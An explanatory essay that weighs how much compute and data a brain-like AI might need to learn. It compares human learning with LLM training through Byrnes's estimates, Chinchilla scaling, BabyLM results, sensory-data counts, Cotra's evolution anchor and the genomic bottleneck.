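Frontier runs are now so large that even an inefficient copy of the brain's method could succeed. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, an algorithm 1,000 times less compute-efficient would need 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used. In the discussion beneath *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers would probably start with a version about this inefficient, run it on a very large cluster, and take a while to close the gap. Byrnes thinks a startup or university group may well find the new algorithm, and would then try to reach human level with whatever chips it had.

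### Training cost and running cost

A brain uses about as much computation while it learns as while it works, so Byrnes's ratio of 20 between training compute and running compute equals the ratio of training time to running time. He believes Karnofsky extrapolated from LLMs to get the far higher ratio for AI, "several hundred million".

Suppose an AI runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, which is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If the ratio of training compute to a year of running compute is 20, training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the ratio is 300 million, training takes about 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as training Grok 4 took.

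The way LLMs learn explains why their ratio is so high. An LLM handles text in fragments called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. For each token, running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, the parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about 6, because the program must also work backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter. If the model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, then:

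- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- compute to run the model for T tokens ≈ 2 × N × T
- ratio of training to running ≈ 3 × D / T

The size of the model cancels out, so the ratio depends on how much text the model reads in training compared with how much it handles in a year of work. A model that trains on 15 trillion tokens and then works at ten tokens per second has a ratio of about 140,000. Larger models need more text, which raises the ratio. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed budget of training compute is best used with about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling.

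According to Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman applies the same rule to people. He argues that a learner as large as the human brain should train for millions of years. In his view, early humans died of other causes long before that, so the ability to keep learning for that long gave no evolutionary advantage, and humans train for far less than the optimal time. The figure could come from counting each of 10^14 synapses as one parameter. The rule then calls for 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about 6 million years at ten per second.

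Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's memory is much too small. If a person stores 10 gigabytes, at one byte per parameter, the same calculation gives about 600 years, and his later limit of 100 gigabytes gives about 6,000. Both are still much longer than anyone's education, so Shulman's point partly holds. Byrnes also thinks the argument fits badly with evidence that people's skills plateau, although he concedes that other changes with age make this less clear-cut. He suspects that the cortex learns so differently from an LLM that Chinchilla scaling doesn't even roughly apply to it. He has no full explanation of his own beyond "different algorithms are different".

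If Shulman is right, the low human ratio is less remarkable, but the lifetime compute total stays the same. The brain would have used that compute to run a large network for a short time, and it would still have been enough to produce an engineer. By the Chinchilla rule, a smaller network trained for longer would use the same compute even better. But it would need far more experience than 20 years can provide, so Shulman's argument doesn't explain how people manage with so little experience.

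### Testing the thousandfold claim

Byrnes claims that brain-like AI will need 1,000 times less training compute than GPT-4, which would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a third of what a brain performs in 20 years at his upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s. He must therefore be assuming that the AI needs less than this limit, but he is using only a small part of the hundredfold reduction he allows for not simulating neurons. With the full reduction, 20 years of learning would take at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than training GPT-4.

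Ten H100s at peak speed perform 10^16 FLOP/s and would finish 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 23 days, close to the "couple weeks" that Byrnes expects training to last. In a note to *Foom & Doom 1*, he assumes that an AI could learn more than 100 times faster than a person, partly because chips can take each step sooner and partly because many copies can learn from different experiences at once. He adds that people are inefficient learners, at least by the standards of someone trying to build an AGI. Ten H100s match 100 brains running at 10^14 FLOP/s each, so they could fit 20 years of learning into 73 days. To finish in two weeks, they would need to learn the same amount with about a fifth of the computation.

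Byrnes's claim that training on one consumer GPU might take "many months" is harder to defend. At 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, an RTX 4090 would take 7.6 years to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP. To finish in a year, either the card would have to run about eight times faster or the algorithm would have to need about an eighth of the compute.

Lower precision could supply much of the speed. The RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10^13 is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100's 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers, which are less exact but quicker to process. With 8-bit numbers, Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at four to eight times its 32-bit speed, depending on how precisely it adds up the results. That would cut training to between one and two years if a brain-like algorithm can learn with such coarse numbers and the card runs at its peak throughout. At 40% of peak, training would take two to five years. Cannell's objection that the card would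 spend most of its time waiting for data applies here too.

Alternatively, the algorithm itself could need less compute. A year on one RTX 4090 at its 32-bit speed is 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, as much as a brain running at 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s would perform in 20 years. Byrnes's hundredfold reduction is more than enough for this. But training would then use nearly 8,000 times less compute than GPT-4's did, which is a considerably stronger claim than the thousandfold one.

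He expects researchers to use at least "ten H100s or whatever" rather than a single card, and with ten he doesn't need the discount. Running at 40% of peak speed, ten H100s could do a full lifetime of computation at 10^14 FLOP/s in about six months. At the same utilization and in the same time, a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 100 H100s, which a small company could rent, and one that runs at 10^17 would take 10,000.

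## Do people really learn from so much less data than AI models?

A child hears far fewer words than an LLM reads, and many people take this as evidence that a much better learning algorithm remains to be found. Byrnes relies more on estimates of the brain's computation, but he also thinks the brain needs much less data than today's neural networks. The word counts are fairly reliable, but it is harder to decide what else to count and how to compare learners that end up knowing different things.

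### Counting words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour and estimates a total of roughly 200 million by adulthood.

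Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Forty trillion tokens is roughly 30 trillion words, about 300,000 times the child's 100 million.

The raw data ratio, like the one for compute, doesn't adjust for how much more broadly LLMs learn, so it doesn't show how much text a network would need to learn what a child learns.

### Training networks on a child's share of words

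Since 2023, a contest called BabyLM has tested this. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5, and individual people score about 0.9.

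The winner of the first contest scored 0.85 after training on 100 million words. Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 0.84. So a neural network doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of basic English grammar. But the winner went through its text more than 450 times, reading about 45 billion words in all, so it used extra compute to make up for having less data.

The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people also revisit their memories. Byrnes objects that someone replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to the world, so replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it. Since 2025 the rules have limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries still matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP under this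 limit, but fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

The networks do much worse on rarer constructions. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the best BabyLM models and related experiments. The top BLiMP score was 0.86, but a small model trained on 10 million words scored only 0.65 on constructions that linguists cite as hard to learn from examples alone. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training it on 50 million words didn't help. By age five, children handle syntax much as adults do. Bazin and colleagues estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by then, though the yearly rates that Warstadt's team uses would give only 10 to 35 million.

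According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the fourth contest keeps the 100-million-word limit and adds a multilingual track. Yang, Zhu and colleagues recorded the leaderboard for the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026 in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). Their own entry, which an AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed, ranked first. The ten models they list scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The models scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical common sense, where random guessing would give 37.5%.

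The contests also cast doubt on the idea that children learn quickly because adults teach them well. In the first contest, 13 of the 31 teams ordered their training text by difficulty, and most saw no consistent improvement. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children rather than Wikipedia. They suggest that children may pick up on cues in that speech that networks don't, such as who is talking.

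BabyLM models are tiny, however. One of the organisers' reference models for 2025 had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens during training, which takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s does that much computation in just over three hours. The contest therefore can't show what a network would learn from the number of words a child hears if it also used as much compute as a child's brain.

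### Adding the senses

Children also see, hear and touch things. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.
- The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and he allowed 10 bytes per second for each, which gives 1.15 × 10^15 bytes.
- An LLM's training text was about 10^13 tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes.

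On these figures, the child has received 57 times as much data as the LLM. Under the same assumptions, a 12-year-old has received about 170 times as much.

The 2026 LessWrong essay that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons corrects this estimate in an appendix. Measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see much the same scene, so the second adds only about 20% more information. The corrected rate is 1.2 × 10^7 bits per second, which gives 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12.

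Training sets have also grown, to about 4 × 10^13 tokens. Text is partly predictable, so the essay counts only 4 bits of information per token, or 1.6 × 10^14 bits in total. The child's retinas have sent about 15 times as much information as the text contains, so by this measure people don't learn from less data than AI models.

But each moment of sight is also highly predictable from the one before, and the correction doesn't account for most of this. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that this makes the raw flow of sensory data meaningless, and gives the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a screen. He notes that AI systems can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child took in one new picture per second at 300 tokens each, that would be 60 billion tokens by age 12, about 1/700 the size of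 the largest text collections. Patel's estimate for all the senses up to adulthood is similar, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens.

The two ways of counting differ by a factor of 10,000, and nobody knows which is closer to what a brain can use. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would include the images as well as the text that companies train their models on.

Training small language models on pictures as well as text has so far done little to improve them. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both beat the organisers' reference models. This is weak evidence about children, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for watching people talk about the things around them.

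### Blind and deafblind people

Byrnes, Patel and Branwen all point out that people can do without much of this sensory data. Byrnes recalls that more than 99% of the data entering the brain is visual, yet says that people born blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Branwen says that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks, but that their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal. These are general observations, and none of the three cites test scores.

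If they are right, the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. Byrnes thinks sight and hearing together supply more than 99.5% of sensory input. If so, a deafblind child's other senses would carry less than a thirteenth as much information as the largest text collections, even with no allowance for repetition. The LessWrong essay, by contrast, supposes that the other senses together might match vision. Byrnes says he didn't check his percentages and that the way to calculate them is controversial.

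The argument doesn't show that a child could learn as well from words alone. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets responses from other people. A child who has picked up and dropped many cups may need to hear the word "cup" only a few times, because the child already knows the object. An LLM trained only on text has to work out what a cup is from the words that appear around "cup". Physical and social experience could therefore matter a great deal even if it amounts to few bits.

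### Would a bigger network need less data?

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain may be very large. If each of its 10^14 synapses counts as one parameter, it has 10 to 20 times as many parameters as the largest AI models, which outsiders estimate have 5 to 10 trillion. The LessWrong essay argues that the brain evolved to be so large because each lifetime provides little data, and a larger network can learn more from it.

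The DeepMind study behind the Chinchilla rule makes it possible to estimate how much this could help. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts a model's error at guessing the next token, L, from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error from the network's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to their training runs.

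Suppose a developer divides a fixed compute budget between N and D so as to make L as small as possible. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so doubling one means halving the other. At the best division, a slight shift in either direction makes no difference to the error, which requires that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If the network becomes infinitely large, the size term vanishes. The data term can then grow to equal the old total without making the model any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that now suffices,

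D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

DeepMind's constants were α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, so an infinitely large network would need about 8.5 times less data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, lower the factor to about 7. Patel makes the same argument with a factor of about 10 and concludes that humans must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

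His limit applies only to models that start from the best division of compute between model size and data. Developers often train smaller models on much more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case, with nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large network could match Llama's predicted error with about 170 times less data, but that is still 90 billion tokens, or 900 times a child's 100 million words.

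Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far compute can replace data. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, but set no limit on compute. With the usual training method, bigger networks and more passes through the text eventually made the results worse, because the networks fitted the quirks of their training text. The team largely prevented this with a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times the usual strength. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. Extrapolating to infinitely many networks of infinite size, they estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. This gain is about as modest as the factor of 7, though it isn't the same quantity, because the standard method here already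 included repeated passes and larger networks.

It is doubtful that the formula applies to brains. A brain with 10^14 synapses and 200 million words has 500,000 synapses per word, while the Chinchilla rule calls for one parameter per 20 tokens. Besiroglu's team left out five training runs with very few tokens for their model size because the formula fitted them badly. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) also found the largest errors where model size and data were most out of balance. It gets better predictions by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power, L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E. The derivation above still works for this version, but the fitted exponents are different.

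How much data a larger network saves depends heavily on the exponents. When α and β are equal, an infinitely large network cuts the data needed by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 4 if β is 0.5 and 32 if β is 0.2. A brain might have quite different exponents from a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, or follow no such formula. That weakens Patel's argument, but also the claim that size explains the gap, since the main evidence that size saves data comes from transformers, where the saving is far too small. Byrnes also rejects size as the explanation, because he thinks brains and LLMs learn in very different ways.

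### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system.

The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Patel argues that even if all that time counts as training, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years include about 93,000 waking hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long, which fits his claim. Waymo's took about 7 million hours, only 70 times as long, although Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles. Neither total shows how much driving the systems *needed*, because the cars keep adding miles after they have learned to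 drive.

The car's computer may also be part of the problem. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has more than 3,000 times as many synapses. As with the small Llama model, a small network may need far more data than a large one to reach the same level of skill, and it may be unable to reach some levels no matter how much data it gets.

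Byrnes argues that a company with a general learning algorithm like the brain's could let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. The company could then give it 30 hours of driving lessons and have a human-level driver. He thinks this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so someone would already have done it if they knew how.

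The LessWrong essay proposes staying closer to existing methods by training a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, on about two years of varied driving experience. It estimates a chance of about 60% that this would match a human driver, but suggests the network would be too big for today's car computers. It also acknowledges that researchers still lack some of the ideas needed to teach a network to drive the way people learn. The limits of on-board computers could explain why no company sells such a system, but they are a weaker explanation for why nobody has demonstrated one in a data centre.

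### Learning from a prompt

A trained LLM can also learn quickly. It can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, and it can work with new software after reading the manual once. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns from the text in front of it (its context) without any change to its parameters. Branwen also cites an experiment in which LLMs learned from a single grammar book to translate a language they didn't know.

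This is arguably the fairer comparison with a teenager learning to drive, since both learners start with years of preparation or its equivalent. By this measure, LLMs can look about as quick as people. People also play some games much worse once researchers disguise the familiar objects in them, which shows how much quick learning depends on what the learner already knows.

Patel replies that prepared models still learn many new skills slowly. Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single kind of office work. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. A model also loses what it learned in context when the context ends, unless someone saves it or trains the model on it, whereas a new driver still knows how to drive the next day.

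In-context learning itself takes a lot of data to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained within BabyLM's word limits couldn't reliably learn in context. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 25 to 50 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard, yet young children can learn a new word from a few examples.

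### What remains of the gap

The size of the gap depends heavily on which correction one accepts.

| Comparison | Person | AI | AI's data relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 10^8 words | 4 × 10^13 tokens | 400,000 times |
| Words alone, with an infinitely large network | 10^8 words | 6 × 10^12 tokens | about 56,000 times |
| One new picture per second | 6 × 10^10 tokens | 4 × 10^13 tokens | about 700 times |
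| All information from the retinas | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | one fifteenth |
| Driving, including 16 years of experience | 93,000 hours | 7 to 330 million hours | 70 to 3,600 times |
| Circuits for in-context learning | at most 10^8 words | 2.5 to 5 × 10^9 tokens | at least 25 to 50 times |

Some of these corrections can be combined. Suppose an LLM knows as much as 100 people, as Byrnes guessed of GPT-3, and could have learned a hundredth as much from a hundredth of the text. The ratio for words then falls from 400,000 to 4,000, and an infinitely large network would lower it to about 600. The BabyLM results suggest that these corrections lower the ratio too much, since networks trained on little text lack abilities that every child has.

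Counting one picture per second would multiply a sighted child's data by about 600, which would close the remaining gap. A child born blind doesn't receive those pictures, so unless touch, hearing and movement supply a similar amount of useful information, that child still learns from hundreds of times less data than an LLM.

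## Did evolution already pay for the brain's efficiency?

A child is born with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while an untrained network has no such head start. Some researchers therefore think of evolution as the brain's pretraining. A lifetime of learning would then resemble fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a trained model to a new task, and the compute a person's brain performs in 20 years would be a small part of the total compute needed to produce an adult's abilities.

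Many animals seem to start life already trained. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

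Zador describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life. In the outer loop, natural selection favours the genomes of animals that leave more offspring, so each life is one trial in a much longer search. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both loops. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

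### The cost of the whole search

Cotra's "evolution anchor" estimates the computation that all nervous systems performed between the first neurons and the first humans. It is one of six hypotheses about training compute in her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The calculation has three inputs:

- Animals with neurons have existed for about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
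- About 10^21 of them were alive at any one time, nearly all of them tiny.
- The average ancestor computed about as fast as a nematode worm, which her total implies is 10^4 FLOP/s.

Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP, about 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the compute used in frontier training runs kept growing fivefold every year, it would take 20 years to reach that amount.

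Cotra treats the figure as an upper bound, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that she gave it a weight of only 10%. Some critics doubt that the figure is high enough. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that animals evolve in an environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. A commenter on his post guessed that one graphics card for each human-sized creature would be enough for this. Ten billion cards at 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s would raise Cotra's total by only half. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a much higher estimate of 10^60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. It also lists an increase of up to a millionfold to allow for luck, since intelligent life may rarely evolve and only the planets where it did have anyone to estimate the compute required.

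There are better reasons to expect a lower figure. Natural selection gets very little information from each life, essentially how many offspring the animal left, while the usual way of training a neural network calculates how to adjust every parameter. Much of that selection was also for traits like digestion and immunity, which an AI doesn't need. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn would cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolution is such an inefficient search process.

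### How much a genome can hold

Evolution had to pass on whatever it found through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, which means the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. That is 0.00006 bits for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses.

Evolution therefore can't have stored a finished brain the way a file stores an LLM's parameters. Patel uses this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* against people who call evolution our pretraining. He adds that frontier models take up terabytes and that only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins.

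A list of which neurons connect to which would not fit in the genome either. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10^11), so Zador calculates that listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has a genome large enough to list every connection.

But comparing the genome with the number of synapses may understate how much it could hold relative to what an adult knows. If an adult stores 10 gigabytes of knowledge, as Byrnes first estimated, the genome could hold up to 7.5% as much, or 0.75% on his later limit of 100 gigabytes. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the real share must be lower. Still, a small amount of knowledge that is useful to everyone could save a learner a lot of time. Byrnes's low estimate of human memory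 helps his case on hardware, but it also makes it easier to believe that some important knowledge is innate.

### Growing a network from a small set of rules

A genome can also specify far more connections than it could list individually. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on how much information about brain wiring the genome can pass from one generation to the next. He thinks this limit may be an advantage, because it favours general rules over details that mattered only once. Evolution could have made the genome bigger, as it did in the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours.

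*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with two artificial networks. A large network did the task, and a much smaller one represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, and used its output as the large network's new starting point. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

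| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. In the video game BeamRider, a network played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one, even after about 3,500-fold compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) similarly reports that recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back, did as well on two tasks when they were grown from a compact code as networks trained directly.

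These compression ratios are far below the brain's 600,000, although larger networks may compress further. In Shuvaev's design, the smallest possible "genome" grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

A bigger problem is that the compressed networks didn't learn faster. On the photographs, they started with a higher score but improved at the same rate as an ordinary network trained to that score. People's most striking advantage over AI is how quickly they learn new things, so a good starting score explains only part of that advantage.

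Inherited connections speed up learning a new task only if it resembles the old ones. Starting from the photograph network, learning to read house numbers took one pass through the data instead of about 20, and the compressed version worked as well as the full one. But a network that inherited its connections from handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that inherited nothing.

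### What good assumptions are worth

A prior is what a learner assumes, or is built to expect, before it sees the data for a task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on theirs. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, collects a key and reaches a door. They then changed the game's appearance but kept its underlying structure. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

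| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
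| All of these object cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Most of the changes did not affect a reinforcement learning program that played a smaller version of the game, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders. The one exception was when similar things no longer looked alike. The program then took nearly twice as long, probably because its type of network has a built-in assumption that they do.

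People were still faster than the program when the cues were hidden. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program needed about 4 million. At the same rate of play, the 20 minutes that people averaged in a harder game without visual cues is about 60,000 actions, less than a sixtieth of the program's total in the simpler game. Some of this remaining advantage must come from assumptions that the experiment left alone, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left. But the 20-minute average may be too low, because many players gave up.

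The experiment doesn't show that evolution supplied these assumptions. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that babies have a basic idea of objects by two months and group similar things by three to five months, but don't quickly learn to recognise individual objects until 18 to 24 months. The assumptions that were most useful in the game were the ones that appear earliest, which is consistent with their being partly innate, but people have to learn others, such as that keys open doors.

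In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) wrote such assumptions into a program by hand. Their agent, EMPA, assumes that the world contains objects of different types, that some of them move or chase others, and that things happen when objects touch. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen, tests contacts it hasn't seen yet, and plans by simulating what would happen next.

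The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. All the objects appeared as coloured squares, so neither EMPA nor the people could rely on recognising a key or a monster. The team measured learning efficiency, which combines how many levels a player wins with how few steps that takes. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. A standard deep learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

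This is good evidence that the right assumptions can remove most of a very large gap in data efficiency. It also suggests that the assumptions needn't take up a whole genome, since a handful of researchers wrote them down. But EMPA's task was unusually easy. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of an image, and it represented rules in the same language the games' designers used. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well. They also measured learning in game steps, not FLOP, so the result doesn't show that learning this way takes little compute.

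### Knowledge, design or drives

Researchers disagree about what evolution put into the genome. Zador emphasises innate behaviour and the wiring that supports it. He cites evidence that monkeys prefer faces the first time they see them, but must learn to recognise individuals. If human intelligence depends on thousands of such head starts, engineers will have to find each one or let their systems learn it from data.

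Patel thinks evolution mostly found good *hyperparameters* and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings someone chooses before training, such as the number of layers in a network or how far each example changes its parameters. A loss function defines what counts as an error. Both take up little space, so this view is consistent with the genome's small size. Finding them could still take many trials, since testing a setting properly may require training a whole system with it.

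The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the loss functions the more important discovery. In his account, the genome specifies what the brain finds rewarding or unpleasant, including food, pain, other people's reactions and anything new. A short rule can then guide a lot of learning. For example, a baby that enjoys looking at faces will study thousands of them without its genome having to describe any. Curiosity rewards already help some game-playing programs, but other drives may be harder to reproduce. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that evolution tuned many of them to the details of our ancestors' lives, so developers would have to use compute to find substitutes.

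Byrnes is closest to Patel. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the whole cortex as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections. He agrees in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that evolution tuned some of its architecture and hyperparameters, but he thinks a small team of programmers could probably work these out by trial and error. He mostly rejects comparing the brain to an algorithm that has trained for millions of lifetimes. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he also doesn't think reward functions explain much of the gap in sample efficiency.

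Zador's evidence partly supports Byrnes. The wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, which suggests that evolution reused one general design. Zador also sees no sign that human brains use any basic principle that mouse brains lack. But this similarity to mice weakens Byrnes's argument that the core must be simple because little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. The basic organisation of the cortex is about 100 million years old, and the evolutionary search that produced it began much earlier. The short time since our split from chimpanzees limits what evolution could have added to the ape brain, but it is little evidence of how complicated that brain already was.

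The genome's size doesn't settle this question either. The genome is tiny compared with a list of the brain's synapses but large compared with a computer program. Even the 1–2% that codes for proteins comes to 7.5 to 15 megabytes, or roughly 200,000 to 400,000 lines of code at 40 characters per line. Most of that is for things other than building a cortex, so the relevant part could be short. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says a few hundred lines of code might be enough to train an AGI, but predicts that the training would take at least 1,000 times more compute than a consumer GPU can supply.

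### Repeating, copying or replacing the search

The compute evolution used to find the brain's design matters for AI only if engineers have to repeat the search. Even a much more efficient search could take a very large amount of compute. Cotra's report includes a "genome anchor", which assumes that developers need to find only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Suppose this takes one trial for each of 750 million bytes, and each trial is a human lifetime of 10^24 FLOP. The total is 7.5 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 100 million times less than the evolution anchor but still 1.5 million times more than Grok 4's training used. Short trials on simplified problems could greatly reduce this total, if what worked in them also worked over a lifetime.

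Copying what evolution found would avoid the search, and Byrnes's argument depends on someone managing it. Neuroscientists can now map the connections in small pieces of cortex, and Zador hopes such maps will give AI researchers better designs to start from. But, as biologists found with the worm, a wiring diagram isn't enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. It doesn't show which details matter or how the connections change as the animal learns.

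Pretraining on human text might replace evolution's search. Text contains much of what people have learned about objects, motives and causes, so a network trained on enough of it starts with some of that knowledge. But pretraining can't fully replace the search if, as Patel argues, pretrained models still learn many new skills slowly.

Pretraining also takes a lot of compute. GPT-4's training compute was negligible next to 10^41 FLOP, but it was still 1,000 times what Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need. If training on internet text is the only practical substitute for what evolution supplied, developers can avoid matching evolution's compute, but they will still need a large training run.

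## What in the brain could make learning cheaper?

Even if evolution accounts for much of how efficiently people learn, engineers might be able to copy the parts of the brain's design that matter most. AI systems already include versions of several features that might matter, which gives some evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of each.

A learner's training compute is the number of examples it needs multiplied by the compute it uses on each one. Suppose a new method needs a tenth as many examples. Total compute halves if the method uses five times as much compute per example, but rises fivefold if it uses 50 times as much.

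### Practising in imagination

A chess player can try out a move mentally before touching a piece. In the AI equivalent, model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns from reward and uses a learned model of the world to plan or to practise in imagination. SimPLe, an early example, played Atari video games. It alternated between collecting 6,400 real frames and practising on 16,000 imagined sequences, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

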